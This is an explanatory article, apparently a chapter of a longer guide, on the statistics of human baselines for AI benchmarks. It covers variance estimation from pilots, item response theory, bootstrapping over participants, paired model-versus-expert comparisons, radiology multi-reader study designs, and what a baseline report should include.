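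The four annotators scored between 79% and 82%, and the human baseline is their average, 80%. If four people each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, luck alone will make their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The standard deviation here was only about 1.5 points, so the scores are no evidence that the annotators differed in ability. But four people are too few to conclude that annotators in general are equally good. The individual scores are still much more informative than the average alone, and because all four annotators answered the same questions, it is possible to check whether two people missed the same ones.

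### Choosing the numbers from a pilot

All of these calculations need values for $V_p$, $V_q$ and $V_r$, which researchers can estimate from a small fully crossed pilot. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, uses the estimates to predict how precise other designs would be. The grid of Ana, Ben, Carla and David, who all answered the same eight questions, can serve as an example:

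1. For each answer, predict the result by adding the person's score to the question's score and subtracting the overall score. Ana scored 0.875, question 3 scored 0.25, and the overall score was 0.625, so the prediction for Ana on question 3 is 0.5. Ana's answer was right, which counts as 1, so the error is 0.5.
2. Square all 32 errors and add them up, which gives 2.75. Divide by $(4-1)\times(8-1) = 21$. The result, 0.131, is the estimate of $V_r$.
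3. The variance between the four personal scores is 0.052. Subtract $V_r/8$, the part due to luck on eight questions. This leaves $V_p = 0.036$, a standard deviation of 19 points.
4. The variance between the eight question scores is 0.125. Subtract $V_r/4$, because four people answered each question. This leaves $V_q = 0.092$, a standard deviation of 30 points.

The next step is to try out designs on paper. If the goal is a precise average, researchers can put the estimates into the formulas behind the 200-answer table. If they want to compare individuals, they need the reliability of a personal score, the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people:

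$$\text{shared questions: } \frac{V_p}{V_p + V_r/m} \qquad\qquad \text{separate questions: } \frac{V_p}{V_p + (V_q+V_r)/m}$$

With the values from the 200-answer example, 20 questions per person give a reliability of 0.73 if they are shared and 0.67 if they are separate. Reaching 0.8 takes 30 shared or 39 separate questions per person, and reaching 0.9 takes 67 shared or 87 separate. If each question takes an expert half an hour, even the 30 shared questions take 15 hours per person. Reliable individual scores are therefore realistic for short questions, but tasks that take hours often require too much expert time.

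A pilot with four people gives only rough estimates, so the chosen design should also work if those estimates are wrong. Suppose the experts' true standard deviation is 8 points instead of 15, with the same total variance. Ten experts with 20 separate questions each would have a standard error of 4.3 points, and 20 experts with ten questions each would have 3.9. The larger group still gives a smaller standard error, but the difference may no longer justify the cost of recruiting ten more experts.

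### Scores from incomplete grids

When people answer different questions, their raw scores may not be comparable. Item response theory addresses this by estimating each person's skill $s$ and each question's difficulty $d$ together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}$$

When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When skill is one unit higher, it is 73%, and two units higher, 88%.

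Suppose one expert gets 60% on hard questions with a difficulty of 1, and another gets 80% on easy questions with a difficulty of −1. The formula gives the first expert a skill of 1.4 and the second a skill of 0.4. On questions of average difficulty ($d = 0$), the first would get about 80% and the second about 60%, the reverse of their raw scores.

This correction works only if the data show how hard the two sets are relative to each other. Shared questions show this directly, and random assignment makes large differences in difficulty unlikely. If each expert answered a different, hand-picked set and nobody answered both, the same scores could come from able experts with hard questions or weak experts with easy ones.

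Giving each person a single skill number also assumes that everyone finds the same questions hard. If a historian and a physicist have the same overall skill, the formula gives them the same chance on a physics question. *Do great minds think alike* (Gor, Daumé III and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with the CAIMIRA model, which gives each test-taker several skills. CAIMIRA predicts from a question's text how difficult it is and how relevant each skill is to it, so it can also make predictions for questions nobody has answered.

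One study compared 155 players of a trivia game with about 70 AI systems. The game reveals one clue at a time, from hard to easy. People did better on questions that required an inference from indirect clues, while large language models did better at recalling facts about events and places.

CAIMIRA produced skill profiles for 20 "human agents" rather than for each of the 155 players, because most players had answered only a few dozen questions and only five had answered more than 1,500. Five of the agents were individuals, and the others were groups of 5, 10 or 15 players with similar skill levels. When several members of a group had answered the same question, Gor and colleagues used the majority answer. They chose the groups to cover as many questions as possible, so a group may know about more subjects than any of its members. Grouping fills gaps in the grid well enough to compare types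 of test-takers, but it can't show the skills of individuals who answered too few questions.

Mixed models are a related tool. They treat the participants and the questions as random samples from larger populations and estimate how much each varies:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \mu + a_p + b_q$$

$a_p$ and $b_q$ are again the person and question effects, but on a different scale from the earlier formulas. The model moves the estimates for people who answered few questions towards the group average, as in the earlier example where an expert who scored 90% on ten questions had an estimated true accuracy of 75%.

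NIST used such models to analyse the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a question's estimated difficulty for the language models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. One possible reason is that different questions are hard for people and for models, as on BrainBench. Difficulty estimates used to correct human scores should therefore come from people, even though AI results are cheap. A correction based on AI results could easily go in the wrong direction.

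### Resampling people instead of answers

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. For a human baseline, it should draw whole participants. With ten experts, it draws ten at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It takes all their answers, calculates the average score, and repeats this thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

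In the earlier example, ten experts each answered ten questions and got between 3 and 9 right. A bootstrap that resamples the experts gives a standard error of 6.3 points. Resampling the 100 answers separately gives 4.9, because it treats answers from the same person as unrelated. The 6.3 is still slightly too low, since the direct calculation gives 6.7, and the bootstrap becomes unreliable with fewer than ten people. If everyone answered the same questions and the claim extends to other questions, the bootstrap has to resample the questions as well.

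Cowley and colleagues studied how quickly people and machines learn by having 134 participants sort computer-generated objects into classes. On hard trials with classes they had seen five times, participants averaged 71.9%, with a bootstrap interval of 71.4% to 72.4%. If all participants gave about the same number of answers, an interval this narrow would be correct only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is roughly what luck alone would produce. The interval therefore probably describes the uncertainty in the answers and leaves out differences between people.

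The difference in their main result is far too large for this to matter. On easy trials with a class they had seen only once, people scored 95.8% and the algorithm 54.4%. But on the hard trials above, the algorithm scored higher than people, at 79.6%, and the correct interval for people would be useful there.

### Comparing people and the model on the same questions

If a model has answered every question, as Beam had, researchers can score it on each expert's own questions. Suppose a model gets 75 of the 100 questions right that the ten experts divided among themselves:

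| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's correct answers | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Model's correct answers | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Difference | +4 | +5 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The average difference is 1.5 questions out of ten, or 15 points. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 21 points, so the standard error is $21/\sqrt{10}$, or 6.7 points. With the larger multiplier for a sample of ten people, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 30 points. The model is probably better than the average expert, but the data barely support that conclusion.

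This comparison removes any advantage from an easier set of questions. It also reduces the standard error if the two sides tend to miss the same questions, though here only from 7.5 points to 6.7. In other cases, the main benefit is removing the advantage of an easier set. On the word-meaning task, for example, people were scored on 300 of the 1,400 test questions and the AI systems on all of them. People led the best system by only 2.3 points, and rescoring the systems on the same 300 questions would show whether that lead was partly due to an easier sample.

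### Many readers and many cases in radiology

Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. To compare two types of scan, researchers ask several doctors, called readers, to interpret scans of many patients, called cases. The result depends on which readers and cases the study includes. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a review of how the US Food and Drug Administration assesses such devices, explains that conclusions can extend to other doctors and patients only if both samples are representative and the analysis accounts for variation in both.

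Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, present software for planning these studies. Their example builds on a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI scan from 114 patients. Accuracy was the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with a tear as more suspicious than one without. The software calculates how many cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the scan types:

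| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

Three readers are too few, even with 2,000 cases. With five or more readers, the total number of readings required stays at roughly 2,000 to 2,150, so adding readers mainly reduces the number of patients required.

The required number of cases also depends on what the researchers want to claim. With five readers, 213 cases are enough for a claim about other readers and other patients. A claim about these five readers alone needs 126, and a claim about readers in general on these particular cases needs 166. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, they advise limiting the conclusion to the readers in the study. They add that researchers too often fail to state which claim they are making.

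In the most common design, every reader interprets every case. Hillis and Schartz also describe two designs that require fewer readings from each reader but more cases in total. In a partitioned design, each reader gets a different set of cases. In the other design, researchers divide the readers and cases into groups, and each reader interprets all the cases in their own group and only those. Readers within a group can then be compared on the same cases.

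*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* divided 480 prostate scans among 16 readers, 30 each. Each reader read their scans twice, four weeks apart, once with AI assistance and once without. Half of each reader's scans came with AI first, and the other half came without it first. Dividing the scans does little harm here, because the study compares the same doctor on the same scan under two conditions. This design would be much weaker for finding out which doctors are best.

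Radiology papers often report each reader's results, which can change the conclusion. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists and an AI model looked for a type of bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. The radiologists correctly cleared 77.1% of the children without the condition on average, and the model cleared 81.7%, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. But two of the radiologists scored 87.2% and 89%, above the model, and the third scored 55%. If each radiologist counts as one observation, the 95% interval for radiologists in general runs from about 30% to 100%. The significant result therefore applies to these three people's readings and is almost no evidence about radiologists in general.

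A larger group allows more specific claims. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* compared 204 radiologists from 11 countries with eight commercial AI models on the same set of X-ray images. For mammography, the radiologists were more accurate overall, but the AI models were not inferior to the least experienced radiologists. A hospital that employs mostly junior doctors would learn more from that comparison than from the overall average.

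Most studies are much smaller. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 studies, found a median of six readers, and 11 of the studies did not describe the readers' experience. In *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023) examined 29 studies of doctors working with and without AI. Most had between 2 and 16 participants, and none explained how the researchers had chosen that number. Nuutinen and Leskelä cite a recommendation of 10 to 15 experts. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average score of a group that size has a standard error of at least 4 to 5 points, however many questions each expert answers. A group that size can therefore detect only a large gap between people and a model.

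AI researchers can borrow radiology's statistical methods as well as its designs. Several of these methods also work for right-or-wrong results, like those in a benchmark grid, and free software is available.

### More raters or more examples

A similar trade-off arises when people label examples instead of taking a test. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google study of this trade-off that used simulations based on real ratings, such as judgements of whether a comment is toxic. The study varied the number of examples from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per example from 1 to 500 to test how reliably each combination could detect a difference between two AI models.

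The best balance between the number of examples and the number of raters per example depended on the measure. Adding examples helps more if a model only has to match the majority vote, while adding raters per example helps more if it has to match the whole range of opinion. Korn and Welty found that the usual one to five raters per example are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. With the right balance for the chosen measure, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

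This resembles the result for test scores, where dividing the questions is efficient for estimating the average and overlap is useful for comparing people. But the numbers don't apply to a human baseline, because Korn and Welty studied how opinions about an example vary, whereas a baseline measures how often people are right. Ten raters per example would also not show which raters are consistently better unless the same people rated many examples. A benchmark with a subjective answer key may need both kinds of study, one to establish the key and one, with different people, to measure how well a person matches it.

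### Specialists who cannot answer each other's questions

Shared blocks of questions don't work if the benchmark has no questions that both a plasma physicist and an ecologist could reasonably answer. A block of general science questions would allow their scores to be compared, but it would measure general knowledge rather than skill in their own fields.

The minimum solution is to recruit at least two people per speciality and assign that speciality's questions to them at random, or give them all the same questions. Researchers can then estimate how much specialists within a field differ. Suppose two people in each of three fields answer 20 separate questions each:

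| Field | Scores | Half the squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 60% | 200 |
| B | 50% and 45% | 12.5 |
| C | 70% and 40% | 450 |

The variance of two scores is half their squared difference, which averages 221 over the three fields. Judging by the variation within each person's answers, luck and differences between the questions account for about 118 of this. That leaves 103, so the estimated standard deviation of true ability within a field is about 10 points. Making this estimate requires at least two people per field. It is very rough because it rests on only three pairs, and it assumes that the spread is similar in all fields.

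Jaffe and Sherburn's study, with 24 specialists and eight problems, provides 16 independent comparisons between people who worked on the same problem, more than five times as many as in the example. Publishing each attempt's score on a common scale would let readers estimate how much such specialists differ and how a typical one compares with the model.

Even with several people per field, researchers can say only that a model scored higher or lower than specialists who answered questions in their own fields. They can't rank a chemist against a biologist or say what share of all scientists the model would beat. Like *SciPredict*, other papers with tailored baselines should report which backgrounds they matched with which questions, because readers can't otherwise judge whether the participants were specialists in the relevant field.

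### What to report

Cowley and colleagues base their framework on three principles: researchers should take account of differences between people and machines, test both on the same or closely matched questions, and follow good practice from psychology. In their study, they used invented objects so that people could not rely on past experience, and showed blurred reminders so that poor memory would not determine the result. They also recommend a pilot, a random order of questions, attention checks and ethical review, and they exclude members of the research team from taking part.

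Official guidance is less detailed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for statistically robust human baselines and a documented method of combining scores, but leaves expert assessment outside its scope. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide on automated tests of AI systems. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard researchers developed in consultation with experts from government and AI companies, has the most specific requirements for human scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with STREAM and found that the reports gave many recommended details inconsistently and left a few out entirely.

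A short report on a human baseline should cover the following:

- The number of participants, their fields and experience, how the researchers recruited them, and whether any of them helped to create the benchmark. The experts in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* came from the group that had helped develop its tasks and scoring rules, and the paper rightly warns that their score does not represent independent experts.
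- The time allowed and the time people actually took, their pay, their training, and the tools they could use, including AI.
- How many questions each person answered, how many people answered each question, and whether the assignment was random, shared or matched to speciality.
- How many people dropped out or were excluded, and why.
- The rule for combining answers, with the model's answers combined in the same way.
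- Every participant's score and number of questions, and an estimate of the spread in true ability if the design allows one.
- A confidence interval that treats people as the unit, with a statement of which people and questions it covers.
- The model's score on the same questions that the participants answered.

The report should include the grid, with codes instead of participants' names, if the questions and the participants' privacy allow it. Readers can then check the interval or calculate a different summary.

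For the invented test of ten experts and a model, a poor sentence would be:

> The model scores 75%, exceeding human expert performance (60%).

A better version takes more words:

> Ten biologists with PhDs, recruited through a freelancing platform, each answered 10 of the 100 questions, assigned at random. They worked alone, without AI, for up to 30 minutes per question. They averaged 60%, with individual scores from 30% to 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the average score of biologists recruited this way is 45% to 75%. The model attempted each of the same questions once and scored 15 points higher (95% confidence interval 0 to 30 points). Ten questions per person are too few to estimate what share of biologists the model would outperform.
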